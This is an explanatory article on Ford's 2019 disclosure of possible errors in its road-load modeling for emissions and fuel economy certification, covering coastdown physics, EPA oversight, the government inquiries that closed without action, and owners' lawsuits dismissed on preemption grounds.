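# Ford's 2019 Disclosure of Possible Errors in Its Emissions and Fuel Economy Testing

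## How carmakers test their own vehicles for the US government

In February 2019, Ford told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's vehicle emissions regulator, about a possible error in its emissions and fuel economy testing. A handful of employees had questioned how the company calculated road load, the resistance that a test laboratory applies to a vehicle to simulate driving on a road. Ford said it had not determined whether the concern affected any fuel economy label or emissions certification. The government investigations that followed ended without action against the company.

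### Who tests and who checks

A carmaker may not sell a new model in the United States until EPA has issued a certificate of conformity for it, which confirms that the design meets the federal limits on exhaust pollutants. The carmaker does most of the work in this process, called certification. It runs test vehicles, usually pre-production prototypes, through prescribed driving cycles in its own laboratory and sends EPA the results with a technical description of the vehicle. According to EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*, a 2020 filing on the program's paperwork requirements, agency staff receive a notice when a certification result arrives and then consider whether to repeat the test at EPA's own laboratory. Most results never undergo this repeat, which is called a confirmatory test.

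The same tests produce the fuel economy figure on a new car's window sticker. Buyers know it as the EPA estimate, and it is legally EPA's, though EPA usually has not measured it. The agency adopts the carmaker's figure as its own once it is satisfied with the figure, as the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *In re Ford Motor Company F-150 and Ranger Truck Fuel Economy Marketing* (2023). The Department of Transportation uses the carmaker's fuel economy data to judge whether its fleet meets the national standard, and the Internal Revenue Service uses them to levy the "gas guzzler" tax.

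### Road load and the coastdown test

In the laboratory, a driver follows a speed trace on a screen while the vehicle's drive wheels turn a set of rollers called a dynamometer. The government's consumer page *How Vehicles Are Tested* compares the machine to an exercise bike, and as on an exercise bike, someone has to set the resistance. Because the vehicle stays in place, it meets no wind, so the dynamometer has to supply the missing air resistance in the right amount at every speed.

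That amount depends on the vehicle's road load: the total force resisting it at steady speed on a level road, from air drag, tires and driveline friction. Engineers describe it with a short formula,

F(v) = A + Bv + Cv²

where v is the speed and F the force. A stands for the resistance that hardly varies with speed, most of it from the tires flexing as they roll. C stands for air drag, which grows with the square of the speed, so that doubling the speed quadruples it. B picks up whatever rises in simple proportion to speed, such as some of the friction in the driveline, and is often small. With these three coefficients the laboratory can set the rollers for any speed in the test.

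To find them, a carmaker can take the vehicle to a track. In a coastdown test the driver brings it to high speed on a straight, level course, shifts into neutral and lets it roll. Nothing now drives the vehicle forward, so road load alone slows it, and Newton's second law gives

m·dv/dt = −F(v)

where m is the mass and dv/dt the rate at which the speed changes. The minus sign marks a force acting against the motion. Engineers know the mass from a scale and read the deceleration off the speed record. Multiplying the two gives the force at each speed the vehicle passed through, and fitting a curve to those forces gives A, B and C.

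The federal rules reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Overview of road-load determination procedures* cover road load at speeds from 115 down to 15 km/h (71.5 to 9.3 mph) for vehicles rated at up to 14,000 pounds fully loaded. The result must apply to a dry, level road at 20 °C with no wind. Because real tracks slope slightly and have some wind, testers run the vehicle in both directions, average the values and correct for the weather.

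This example uses round numbers for a hypothetical pickup with a mass of 2,200 kg, A = 200 N, B = 0 and C = 0.78 N·s²/m². The example ignores the wheels and other rotating parts, whose spin makes a vehicle coast as if it were somewhat heavier. At 30 m/s (67 mph), the road load is 200 + 0.78 × 900, or about 902 N. Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of 0.41 m/s², so the truck takes about 4.9 seconds to slow from 31 to 29 m/s. At 10 m/s, the force is only 278 N, and slowing from 11 to 9 m/s takes nearly 16 seconds.

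An engineer who had only those two times could calculate the forces, 902 N and 278 N, and work backwards to A and C. With B at zero, the difference of 624 N must come from air drag. Dividing it by the difference in v² (900 − 100 = 800) gives C = 0.78, and subtracting the drag from either force gives A = 200. A real analysis works the same way but uses the whole speed record instead of two points.

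If the company's figure for the force is 10% too low, it describes a truck that would need about 5.4 seconds to slow from 31 to 29 m/s, about half a second longer than the actual truck. That difference is easy to measure, but a downhill slope of 0.4%, too slight for most drivers to notice, would add about as much time. This is why the truck is run in both directions. The federal rules also rely on this inverse relation between force and time. For the cold-weather test, they allow a carmaker to multiply each coefficient by 1.1 to approximate a coastdown that is 10% shorter.

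### Where engineering models come in

Coasting every version of every vehicle would take a lot of track time. For the example truck, a single run from 115 to 15 km/h would last about two and a half minutes and cover more than two kilometers. A pickup also comes with various cabs, beds, axles and tires, each of which changes the road load a little. The rules require "representative" coefficients for each vehicle a certificate covers. They also allow a carmaker to use methods equivalent to the standard coastdown procedure, including "analytical modeling", as long as it applies good engineering judgment.

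A model can calculate a truck's road load before anyone drives it, by adding up the parts. For air drag, C is half the product of the air density and the vehicle's drag area, a measure of its size and shape that engineers can find in a wind tunnel. With the reference air density in the federal rules, 1.17 kg/m³, a drag area of 1.33 m² gives the example truck's value of 0.78. Tire resistance is roughly a fixed fraction of the truck's weight, and engineers can measure that fraction on a tire rig. A fraction of 0.93% gives the 200 N in the example.

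Engineers then check the model with track tests. If it predicts that the truck will take 4.9 seconds to slow from 31 to 29 m/s, and the truck does, the model passes. If it predicts 5.4 seconds instead, it has understated the force slowing the truck by about 10%, and the engineers have to find out which part of the model is wrong. The coastdown is of limited help with this because it measures only the sum of the losses. *Using Transmission Data to Isolate Individual Losses in Coastdown Road Load Coefficients* (Moskalik, 2020) addresses how to separate them. Engineers also use judgment in deciding which versions of a truck to test on the track and how large a gap between prediction and measurement to attribute to the weather.

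Ford said in 2019 that it established road load through engineering models, which it validated with vehicle testing, including coastdowns. It said the employees' concern was about the "analytical modeling". The rules permit modeling, so the issue was how Ford had done it.

### From road load to fuel economy and emissions

A road load that is 10% too low makes fuel economy look better by less than 10%, because the engine also burns fuel to accelerate the vehicle, overcome its own internal friction, and idle. Accelerating the example truck at 1 m/s² takes 2,200 N, while its road load at 10 m/s is 278 N, so a 10% error in road load at that moment lowers the total force at the wheels by only about 1%. At a steady 30 m/s, the same error lowers the force at the wheels by the full 10%, but the engine still burns fuel to overcome its internal friction.

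The effect of a road-load error on measured fuel economy depends on the driving cycle. An older government leaflet, *Where Do MPG Estimates Come From?*, put idling at about 18% of the city test and the top speed at 56 mph, whereas the highway test averages 48 mph and has no stops until the end. A road-load error should therefore affect the highway figure more. If road load accounted for half of the fuel burned in a test (an assumption for illustration), understating it by 10% would cut measured consumption by 5%, and a truck that really gets 20 mpg would test at about 21 mpg.

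An error in the rollers' resistance would also affect emissions results, because the laboratory measures emissions and fuel economy in the same test. A hose collects exhaust from the tailpipe. Technicians calculate how much fuel the engine burned from the carbon in the exhaust, and they measure the pollutants with gas analyzers, as EPA describes in *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*. If the rollers resist too little, the engine does less work than it would on a level road, which affects every reading. Carbon dioxide falls nearly in proportion to fuel use. Nitrogen oxides and other pollutants may not, since they depend heavily on the temperature of the engine and the catalytic converter, but a result from the wrong load is still not evidence that the vehicle meets the limit. Ford's disclosure therefore covered emissions certification as well as fuel economy.

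In 2019 the test results were also used to apply federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. EPA repealed those limits in February 2026, along with the testing they required. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the repeal did not change the standards for traditional pollutants or fuel economy, so both still depend on road load. In May, EPA (2026) proposed further changes to the certification test protocols.

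### What EPA can do about doubtful data

On paper, EPA has broad powers over the data carmakers submit. Under the rule in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator*), it can call in any test vehicle and run the tests itself. If its result differs from the carmaker's, it repeats the test, up to four times in all, and rejects that vehicle's data if no two results agree by then. When the two laboratories' figures correlate badly, EPA may refuse all of the company's fuel economy data until the company finds the cause and shows that the data are valid. It can also demand more tests, even on data it has already accepted, if it has reason to believe that the company departed from the procedures or used faulty equipment. It can then recalculate the company's fleet average, and the company can ask for a hearing.

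If EPA decides not to run its own confirmatory test, the carmaker must repeat the test when that configuration has failed an emission standard before or when the first test showed high emissions. If the fuel economy results of the two tests differ by 3% or more, the carmaker must test again unless it accepts the lower figure. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit also listed higher-than-expected fuel economy as a condition that requires the carmaker to retest. The 2026 text of the rule no longer includes that condition, although EPA may still request a retest for that reason on the high-speed, air-conditioning and cold-weather cycles. If nobody runs a confirmatory test, EPA must accept the data as submitted.

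During the model year, EPA may correct a label value that it finds to be wrong, or order the carmaker to do so. If EPA determines that a company intentionally submitted false, incomplete or misleading information, it may void the certificates based on that information, and the company cannot sell a vehicle without a certificate. Civil and criminal penalties may follow, though federal policy can reduce them for companies that report themselves. An honest miscalculation can still invalidate a company's data and labels, but this particular power to void certificates applies only to deliberate misstatement.

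The Sixth Circuit wrote that EPA confirms 15–20% of results through its own tests. The court took the figure from *How Vehicles Are Tested*, which still included it in September 2025, but EPA's other publications suggest a lower share: 10% to 15% in a 2020 filing and approximately 15% on a page last updated in August 2024. Newer EPA documents give no figure. *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*, updated in December 2025, says that the laboratory tests "a portion" of new cars and trucks, and *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026) commits the agency to continue confirmatory testing. About 15%, as of 2024, is the safer figure. The share may have fallen since then, as staffing for the program that includes this work dropped from 324.8 workyears in 2025 to an estimated 265.6 in 2026. EPA has asked for 303.7 in 2027, when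 it expects to handle about 4,900 certification requests for vehicles and engines.

The percentage matters less for an error in road load, though, because a second laboratory that sets its rollers from the carmaker's coefficients will repeat the carmaker's mistake and get matching results. Carmakers submit the road-load forces and the vehicle's weight as specifications that a laboratory needs to run the test. EPA says its confirmatory testing is meant to verify the carmaker's results and make sure that the two laboratories correlate. To catch a road-load error, somebody has to take the vehicle back to a track, as the truck owners who later sued Ford did, or have inside knowledge of how the company arrived at its coefficients.

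## What Ford reported and how the investigations ended

### The employees' reports and Ford's inquiry

In September 2018, "a handful of employees" used Speak Up, Ford's internal reporting channel, to raise a concern about the analytical modeling. Ford disclosed the concern on February 21, 2019, in a statement by Kim Pittel, its group vice president for sustainability, environment and safety engineering.

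Pittel did not say who the employees were, where they worked in the company or which part of the modeling they doubted. They could have questioned the figures for air drag or tires, or the way engineers checked the model against track tests. It is also unclear whether they thought Ford's road loads were too low, which would overstate a truck's fuel economy, or just unreliable. *Ford Investigating Its Fuel Efficiency and Emissions Data after Employee Tip-Off* (Dobush, 2019) described the reporting system as anonymous, but Ford's statement did not use that word.

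In response, Ford hired an outside firm to investigate the road load specifications in its tests and certification applications. Ford did not name the firm in its statement, but Dobush, drawing on the Detroit Free Press, identified it as the law firm Sidley Austin, as did Shepardson of Reuters two years later. Ford also retained independent technical experts and was hiring an independent laboratory to run further coastdown tests. Some newspapers did not distinguish between these roles. The Los Angeles Times, for example, wrote that Ford had hired an outside firm to run tests. The difference affects what the public could expect to learn, because companies often put a law firm in charge of an internal inquiry, and attorney-client privilege can then keep its conclusions confidential.

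Ford planned to begin the review with the 2019 Ranger, a midsize pickup. The Ranger had gone on sale early that year, after the employees made their reports and at most a few weeks before Ford told the regulators. Ford did not explain why it chose the Ranger, and the employees may not have mentioned that truck. The company said it was also assessing other vehicles but did not list them. Dobush wrote that vehicles from 2017 on might have worse mileage and higher emissions than their labels showed, but did not say where the year came from.

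Employees had raised concerns, and by the time of the announcement Ford's own review had also "identified potential concerns with how we calculate road load", according to Pittel. The company was considering changes to the engineering, technical and governance aspects of its modeling. (Governance presumably means who approves a road-load figure and who checks it.) Pittel also said there had been no determination that the matter affected Ford's labels or certifications.

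Both statements can be true, because a model can contain a doubtful step and still give nearly the right force if the step matters little or another error offsets it. Take the hypothetical pickup with A = 200 N and C = 0.78 N·s²/m². If engineers set its air drag 5% too low, the force at 30 m/s is 35 N too low. If they also set its tire resistance about 18% too high, the two errors cancel and the total at that speed is right. At 10 m/s the same errors make the force about 31 N too high, so a full coastdown would show that something was wrong. Only track data could settle whether the problem Ford suspected had so little effect on the total force, and Ford was still hiring the laboratory that would supply more of that data.

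### Telling the regulators and the public

Ford informed EPA on Monday, February 18, 2019, and briefed the agency on its initial findings the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Ford probing emissions testing after workers find problem* (2019). Ford told the public that Thursday.

EPA spokesman Michael Abboud called the information "too incomplete for EPA to reach any conclusions" and said the agency was taking the potential issues seriously. An unnamed EPA official told Bloomberg that the agency viewed Ford's voluntary disclosure as positive and intended to find out whether the discrepancies Ford had found were widespread or isolated. The word "discrepancies" may be the reporter's. If the official used it, the briefing probably included some mismatch between modeled and measured figures, but nobody said how large. The official's positive remark deserves little weight as a judgment on the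 case because it came in the first week, when EPA had barely begun to investigate.

It is less clear when Ford told California. In its February 21 statement, Ford said it had shared its concerns with EPA and CARB officials "this week." David Clegern, a CARB spokesman, told Bloomberg by email that the agency had not heard from Ford as of that day. Ford mentioned only the disclosure to EPA in its annual report for 2018, but in April it said it had told CARB on February 21. Ford and Clegern could both be right if Ford contacted CARB late that day, or if the news had not yet reached CARB's press office. Even by Ford's own dates, CARB learned of the matter three days after EPA, on the same day Ford made it public.

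Ford's decision to go to EPA first is a little surprising, because CARB had played a major part in exposing Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained defeat devices (hardware or software that weakens emission controls outside the official test). Relations between the federal government and California were also at a low point, though no evidence connects their dispute over fuel economy standards with Ford's decision. Transport Topics' *Ford Fesses Up on Emissions Early in Effort to Limit the Damage* reported that the White House said on the day of Ford's announcement that it was breaking off talks with California over future standards. Ford was among the carmakers that had asked President Trump to reopen a review of the existing rules.

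Volkswagen's emissions scandal influenced how people reacted to Ford's disclosure. The scandal had cost Volkswagen about $32 billion by then, and the company had stonewalled regulators for months. Ford immediately said that its concern did not involve defeat devices. Michelle Krebs, an analyst at the car-shopping site Autotrader, credited Ford with listening to its employees and thought it was trying to "nip this in the bud". But the consumer group Public Citizen complained that Ford had "finally admitted" to possible problems months after the employees spoke up, and called for laws to hold the industry accountable.

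Public Citizen's criticism of the delay was reasonable. Ford took about five months to tell EPA and put a new truck on sale in the meantime. But it went to the regulators before the independent laboratory had produced any results. How quickly Ford acted depends on when the company, and not just a few employees, knew about the concern. Ford has published no dates between September and February that would show when that was.

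Ford's shares fell by as much as 3.3% in trading after the market closed on February 21, but were down only 0.8% by 5:36 p.m. in New York and 0.2% later that evening. David Whiston, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Bloomberg that he was not too worried "for now, at least", because the matter sounded to him like a question of testing methodology, "very different from outright cheating and lying". Investors that evening were reacting to a vague announcement, and did not know the size of any error or that a criminal investigation would follow.

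### The criminal investigation

Ford's first securities filing to mention the matter was its annual report for 2018, which had four sentences on it under the heading "Emissions Certification". Ford described a "potential concern" about its certification process but did not mention road load or the employees. It said it would cooperate with any inquiries and could not rule out a material adverse effect on the company.

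In a quarterly report dated April 25 and published the next day, Ford (2019) wrote that the US Department of Justice (DOJ) had opened a criminal investigation into the matter. Ford also said it had notified "a number of other state and federal agencies", which it did not name. In February, Pittel had said the employees' concern was about the modeling. In April, Ford described the matter more broadly, as concerning road load estimations, "including analytical modeling and coastdown testing". Ford did not say whether anyone had found fault with its track tests or whether the investigators wanted to examine everything used to calculate the coefficients.

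Ford said it had learned of DOJ's investigation in the preceding weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Concerns Raised by Ford Workers Led to Criminal Emissions Probe*. Ford did not say what had prompted the investigation. EPA referred Bloomberg's questions to DOJ, which declined to comment, so it is not publicly known whether EPA passed the case to prosecutors or they took it up themselves.

Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Bloomberg that the government opens a criminal rather than a civil investigation when it thinks it "may find evidence that the company intentionally violated the law". John German, an emissions expert who had helped uncover Volkswagen's cheating, said the outcome would depend on whether someone at Ford had reported an honest modeling error or someone had tried to cheat. He thought voluntary disclosure might help Ford avoid harsh penalties.

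Prosecutors had reason to take emissions data seriously at the time. Volkswagen had paid a $4.3 billion penalty in 2017, and Fiat Chrysler had agreed to pay $800 million over illegal software in some of its diesel vehicles. Both cases involved software, but Ford's concerned a calculation, so the closer precedent was the $100 million civil penalty that Hyundai and Kia faced in 2014 over faulty road-load procedures.

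Ford's stock rose 11% on the day of the disclosure, its biggest gain in a decade, because the company had reported unexpectedly good earnings the evening before. That rise hid any loss from the news of the DOJ's criminal investigation, so the share price can't be used to judge how investors reacted to the investigation.

Ford's internal inquiry took longer than the company had expected. In February 2019, press reports suggested that it could last into the summer. In April, Ford spokeswoman Jennifer Flake said that the investigation and technical review would need several more months. Ford later wrote that it had investigated the matter "beginning in 2018 and continuing into 2020", so the inquiry lasted at least fifteen months from the employees' reports. The company has not explained why it took so long. Coasting several models on a track takes only weeks, but Ford also had lawyers examining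 how it had arrived at its figures and was answering several governments at once.

### How the inquiries closed

Ford's annual reports, which appear early each year and cover the year before, are the main source on how the investigations ended. In the report for 2019, Ford added Canada to the list of countries investigating. Environment and Climate Change Canada, the country's environment ministry, had opened an investigation that was then at a preliminary stage. The table follows each government's inquiry through three annual reports.

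| Inquiry | Early 2020 | February 2021 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOJ | Criminal investigation; Ford cooperating | Closed; no further action intended | Closed; no further action intended |
| CARB | Ford cooperating | Closed; no further action intended | Closed; no further action intended |
| EPA | Ford cooperating | Review still open | Closed; no further action intended |
| Canada | Investigation at a preliminary stage | Review still open | Request for information complete |

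On February 5, 2021, Ford disclosed that DOJ and CARB had both notified it that they had closed their inquiries and did "not intend to take any further action". Reuters, Bloomberg and the Associated Press (2021) reported this the same day. EPA's review was still pending then. Most news coverage doesn't include Ford's later reports, so anyone who relies on it will conclude that the review is still pending.

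*Feds End Ford Criminal Probe Over Emissions*, an article on the car news site Jalopnik, raises the possibility that politics played a part. Ford had by then sided with California against the Trump administration on emissions, and a new president had taken office sixteen days before the filing. The article offers no evidence for this, and the passage it quotes from the filing does not give the date of DOJ's notice, which could have come under either administration. CARB's decision also counts against a purely political explanation, because California's regulator does not answer to the White House and it also closed its inquiry without acting.

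EPA took longer, closing its review sometime between Ford's filing in February 2021 and the one a year later. Ford's quarterly reports do not narrow the date, since neither the April 2021 report nor the April 2022 report (Ford, 2022) has an entry on the matter. The Sixth Circuit wrote in a footnote to *In re Ford Motor Company F-150 and Ranger Truck Fuel Economy* (2023), its ruling on truck owners' class actions against Ford, that EPA closed its investigation "shortly before" the trial court's decision of February 23, 2022. EPA therefore probably finished in the winter of 2021–22, nearly three years after Ford first contacted it.

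That footnote also provides confirmation from outside the company. The owners were accusing Ford of fraud and had good reason to dispute that the investigations were over, but on appeal they acknowledged that the DOJ and EPA had closed theirs without further action. Ford's account is the only public source on how the CARB and Canadian investigations ended.

Ford's statement about Canada is weaker than its statements about the American agencies. The company wrote only that the ministry's "request for information has been completed", not that the ministry had closed an investigation or decided against further action. Two years earlier, Ford had used the word "investigation". Ford most likely answered the ministry's questions and heard nothing more. There is no sign that Canada took any action against the company.

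### What Ford and the agencies did not publish

When DOJ and CARB closed their inquiries, Ford said the outcome was consistent with its "own investigation and conclusion that we appropriately completed our certification processes", according to the Associated Press. The AP described the outcome as the agencies' "findings", but the agencies had released none. In the version of the statement in Bloomberg's *U.S. drops criminal probe into Ford's emission-testing flaws* (2021), Ford said only that the agencies had closed their investigations. Bloomberg's headline erred against Ford by referring to "flaws", since no agency had established that there were any.

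Ford's conclusion also concerns only the certification process, and Ford did not say that the Ranger's figures were accurate. An engineer who models a truck's road load with reasonable judgment has followed the federal rules, even if a later coastdown gives a somewhat different force.

The evidence that would show this is not public. Ford did not publish the results of the independent laboratory's coastdowns for the Ranger or any other vehicle, the conclusions of Sidley Austin or the technical experts, or a list of the vehicles it had assessed. It said in 2019 that it might change its modeling, but did not announce whether it had. The notices in which EPA, CARB and DOJ told Ford that they were finished are not public either, so the public cannot know whether any of them gave reasons. None of the employees appears to have spoken publicly, and Ford has not said whether the outcome satisfied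 them.

Indirect evidence suggests that the inquiry did not change Ford's fuel economy labels. Ford announced no correction to the rating of the Ranger or any other model as a result of the inquiry, and a correction would have been hard to hide because ratings are public and buyers expect compensation. When Ford lowered the ratings of six models in 2014, it sent checks to more than 200,000 owners. The Sixth Circuit's 2023 ruling gave a single set of ratings for the 2019 and 2020 Ranger (20 mpg city, 25 highway and 22 combined), which suggests that the figures stayed the same between model years. Ford and EPA therefore either found nothing that called for a new label or found something and left the label unchanged.

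### What "no further action" can mean

An agency that closes an inquiry without acting may have found no error, an error too small to matter, or an error it did not think worth pursuing. The public record does not show which of these applies to Ford, and the reason may differ between agencies.

The argument that Ford made no error rests on Ford's stated conclusion and on the number of agencies that looked into the matter. DOJ, CARB and EPA each had it for roughly two years or more, and at least EPA could have run its own tests. If Ford's road loads had been plainly wrong, one of them might have been expected to say so. The Sixth Circuit's remark that EPA had "found Ford's testing to be acceptable" should carry little weight here, because the judges were describing EPA's acceptance of Ford's data for the published ratings. They were deciding whether the owners could sue at all and had not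 examined any test results.

A small error would fit the record equally well. EPA's rules require a carmaker's fuel economy data to be "reasonable and representative", which the Sixth Circuit read as not requiring strict accuracy. If Ford had understated the Ranger's road load by 4%, and road load accounts for half of the fuel burned in the highway test, measured consumption would be 2% too low, and a truck rated at 25 mpg would really get 24.5. Because labels show whole numbers, a shift of half a mile per gallon changes the sticker only about half the time. A 2% error is also below the 3% gap that triggers a further test. That margin exists mainly to allow for random variation between tests, but an error in the road load coefficients shifts every test of the vehicle in the same direction, so it also affects the company's fleet average.

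An agency might also have found a larger error and taken no action, though the agencies differ in this respect. DOJ prosecutors would have had to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. If they concluded that Ford's engineers had made an honest mistake, they would have closed the case however large the mistake was. DOJ's decision is therefore evidence about whether Ford cheated, but it is almost no evidence about whether the road loads were right.

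EPA could reject data or correct a label without proving intent, so its decision is the better evidence about the numbers. But it too had reasons to stop. Ford had come forward voluntarily, and the agency may have accepted a better modeling method for future vehicles instead of disputing the results for old ones. EPA can correct a label during the model year, but the 2019 Ranger's model year had ended long before EPA closed its review. Timing does not fully explain the decision, though, because EPA could have acted earlier or on newer trucks with the same coefficients.

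A large and deliberate understatement fits the evidence worst. It would mean that prosecutors missed the intent, that two regulators overlooked or tolerated the effect, and that Ford itself drew their attention to it. A modest, honest error or no error at all is much easier to reconcile with what happened. Ford's coastdown results could show whether there was an error, but they remain private. The only independent track figures in public are from the truck owners who sued, and the owners say that their trucks met more resistance than Ford had reported to EPA.

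## Owners' road tests and the lawsuits against Ford

By early May 2019, within two weeks of the news that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation, truck owners were suing Ford. Experts working for the owners measured the trucks' road load on a track, and their results are the only public test evidence that Ford's figures were wrong. No court considered the results, because the judges decided that federal law barred the owners' claims even if all their allegations were true.

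### The tests

The most complete tests covered one 2018 F-150 and one 2019 Ranger, both four-door trucks with two-wheel drive. The owners first reported the results in *Brewer v. Ford Motor Company* (2019), a complaint they filed that July. They repeated the results thirteen months later in *Ceremello v. Ford Motor Company* (2020) without adding another vehicle. The experts chose trucks that matched entries in EPA's public test database so they could compare their own road-load coefficients with those Ford submitted.

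They followed J2263, the engineering standard for coastdowns that the federal rules cite. Each truck had just over 4,000 miles on it and was loaded to its official test weight. The driver warmed the truck up at 50 mph for more than half an hour, then let it coast from about 80 mph to below 9 mph six times in each direction. A wind gauge on a boom in front of the truck recorded the airflow during the runs.

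Both trucks met more resistance than Ford had reported. The F-150's road load at 50 mph was 142 pounds of force according to the coefficients in the complaints, 25% more than the 114 pounds in Ford's data. The Ranger's was 141 pounds, 6% more than Ford's 132. The owners put the difference at 20–35% for the F-150 and 5–8% for the Ranger over the speeds that matter most for fuel use.

The experts then set a dynamometer to their own coefficients, ran the city and highway tests, and converted the results to label values with EPA's formulas. For the city figure the formula is

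label mpg = 1 / (0.004091 + 1.1601/x)

where x is the fuel economy on the rollers. It lowers the laboratory result to allow for conditions that the two basic tests leave out, so the Ranger's 18.3 mpg corresponds to about 23 mpg on the rollers.

| | City (mpg) | Highway (mpg) | Combined (mpg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-150, owners' tests | 17.7 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
| F-150, label | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| Gap | 11.5% | 12.7% | 9.1% |
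| Ranger, owners' tests | 18.3 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Ranger, label according to the complaints and the appeals court | 20 | 25 | 22 |
| Gap | 8.5% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Ranger, official label for two-wheel drive | 21 | 26 | 23 |
| Gap | 12.9% | 10.0% | 10.4% |

The Ranger appears twice because the label in the complaints, which the Sixth Circuit repeated, does not match any 2019 Ranger. The *Ranger* entry in DriveClean, a California state database, lists 21/26/23 for two-wheel drive and 20/24/22 for four-wheel drive. The government's page *2020 Ford Ranger* lists the same figures for the following year, which is better evidence that Ford did not lower the rating than the court's opinion is.

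The experts tested a two-wheel-drive truck, so the gap between its result and the actual sticker is 10–13%. The complaints also list 20.0 and 25.0 mpg as the values in Ford's application to EPA. Those may describe one configuration, while the label averages several. If so, the smaller gap between the test result and the application values is a fairer test of Ford's data, although the gap from the sticker is what mattered to the customer.

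The owners' combined figures are also slightly too high, which weakened their case, because the owners averaged miles per gallon directly, whereas EPA averages the fuel used per mile. EPA's method gives combined results of about 19.6 mpg for the F-150 and 20.3 mpg for the Ranger.

### How much two trucks can prove

The tests came from the plaintiffs. The *Brewer* complaint attributes its allegations partly to "the proprietary investigation of experts" but does not identify the experts or their laboratory. Lawyers in a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, usually advance such costs and recover them only if they win or settle. The measurements may still be right, but a litigant can keep an unhelpful test private, and the public cannot tell whether the experts tested other trucks.

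A second set of lawyers, from the firm Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, also had a Ranger tested, apparently independently. *BFA Files Consumer Class Action Against Ford Motor Company*, the firm's announcement, describes the testers as experts retained by the plaintiffs. The resulting complaint, *Dawson v. Ford Motor Company* (2019), reports a road load 6.9% above Ford's figure at 10 mph and 1.3% above it at 60 mph. The *Brewer* coefficients instead give a road load about 6% below Ford's figure at 10 mph and 5% above it at 60 mph. Some of the difference may reflect different versions of the truck, since the *Dawson* complaint does not give the drivetrain. Still, the two teams followed the same standard on the same model, and their results differed from each other by about as much as either team's differed from Ford's.

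The higher road load cannot fully explain the Ranger's lower city mileage. The owners' road load was at most about 8% above Ford's at every speed tested, so it could have raised fuel use by no more than about 8%, even if the engine had burned all its fuel to overcome road load. But going from 20.0 to 18.3 mpg takes 9% more fuel, and a good part of the fuel in city driving goes to accelerating and idling. The rest of the increase may come from a difference between the two trucks, the drivers or the laboratories, for example. The experts could have checked for such differences by running the same truck on the same rollers with Ford's coefficients, but the complaints report no such run.

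The F-150 result is harder to dismiss. The 20–35% difference in road load is much larger than the disagreement between the two Ranger tests. The truck's fuel economy also fell short of the unrounded values in Ford's application (19.6 mpg city and 26.6 mpg highway), by 10% in the city and 15% on the highway. A road-load error should produce a larger gap on the highway than in the city, and the extra road load could account for most of the highway gap.

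But this was a single truck, and nobody has published a second test of the model. A dragging brake or an unusual set of tires could also raise resistance, although the experts did inspect the brakes, alignment and tire pressures. Repeating the coasting run twelve times reduced the error from wind and timing, but it could not show how much one F-150 differs from the next. The owners would have needed to test several trucks, preferably at a laboratory that both sides accepted, to show that Ford had misstated the road load for a whole model. Showing that Ford had cheated would have required evidence of how its engineers arrived at the coefficients.

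The lawyers had little evidence on that point. In the *Dawson* complaint, they alleged that engineers under pressure to meet management's targets had removed or adjusted mirrors, overinflated tires and repositioned brake pads. They alleged this "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they suspect and hope to prove later. An earlier suit, which the firm Hagens Berman filed on May 6, 2019, went further and accused Ford of installing a cheat device. Ford Authority (2019), a news site about the company, noted that the firm had not said where its evidence came from.

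The owners also cited mileage from road driving. Twenty-six Ranger drivers who logged their fill-ups on the website Fuelly averaged 20.6 mpg, and the car guide Edmunds got 17.4 mpg from an F-150 that it said was rated at 21. These figures are weak evidence about road load, because speed, cargo and weather affect them, and drivers unhappy with their mileage may be more likely to record it.

EPA was in the best position to settle the matter. According to the *Dawson* complaint, the agency began checking some carmakers' road-load figures on production vehicles in 2011, so it could have run its own coastdown test on an F-150. It is not publicly known whether it did so during its review of Ford.

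### From more than twenty lawsuits to one

Lawyers filed more than 20 class actions before any investigation had reported its findings, according to *Ford F-150 and Ranger Fuel Economy Lawsuit Ends*, an article on CarComplaints. On August 1, 2019, a federal panel that groups similar cases sent the lawsuits to Judge Sean Cox in Michigan. Keller Rohrback, a law firm that represented some of the owners, described the case as in active discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other.

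The owners combined their claims into a single complaint of nearly 1,000 pages, alleging fraud, breach of contract and other wrongs under the laws of all fifty states. In the *Brewer* complaint, the lawyers estimated that an F-150 owner would spend about $1,900 extra on fuel over 150,000 miles, or $1.9 billion for all the 2018 trucks. That total assumed that every version of the F-150 had the same error as the one they had tested.

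Ford asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, without examining evidence, and asks whether the law would then allow a remedy. The court therefore assumed the owners' test results were correct, and Ford did not have to answer them with its own coastdowns. Judge Cox of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan granted the motion in *In re Ford Motor Co. F-150 and Ranger Truck Fuel Economy Marketing* on February 23, 2022. He accepted all three of Ford's main arguments: that federal law preempted the claims, that the dispute belonged before EPA first, and that the owners had not properly stated their claims of misrepresentation. The Sixth Circuit affirmed the dismissal 3–0 on April 21, 2023, relying on preemption alone.

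### Why federal law barred the claims

Preemption is the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, including claims that people bring under it. Courts usually presume that Congress did not intend to displace state law in fields that states have long regulated, such as consumer fraud. The Sixth Circuit did not apply that presumption to the Ford case because of *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision. Patients in *Buckman* claimed that they had been injured by bone screws that were approved because of fraud against the Food and Drug Administration. The Supreme Court ruled against them, reasoning that the presumption does not apply because the relationship between a federal agency and a company it regulates is federal from beginning to end.

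The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the estimate on the sticker is legally EPA's, so an owner who sues over it is disputing a federal figure. In the court's view, a jury deciding the claim would have to determine whether Ford's data were right, which is the decision Congress gave to EPA. The court added that EPA balances accuracy against the cost of testing, and that jurors who insisted on more accuracy would upset that balance.

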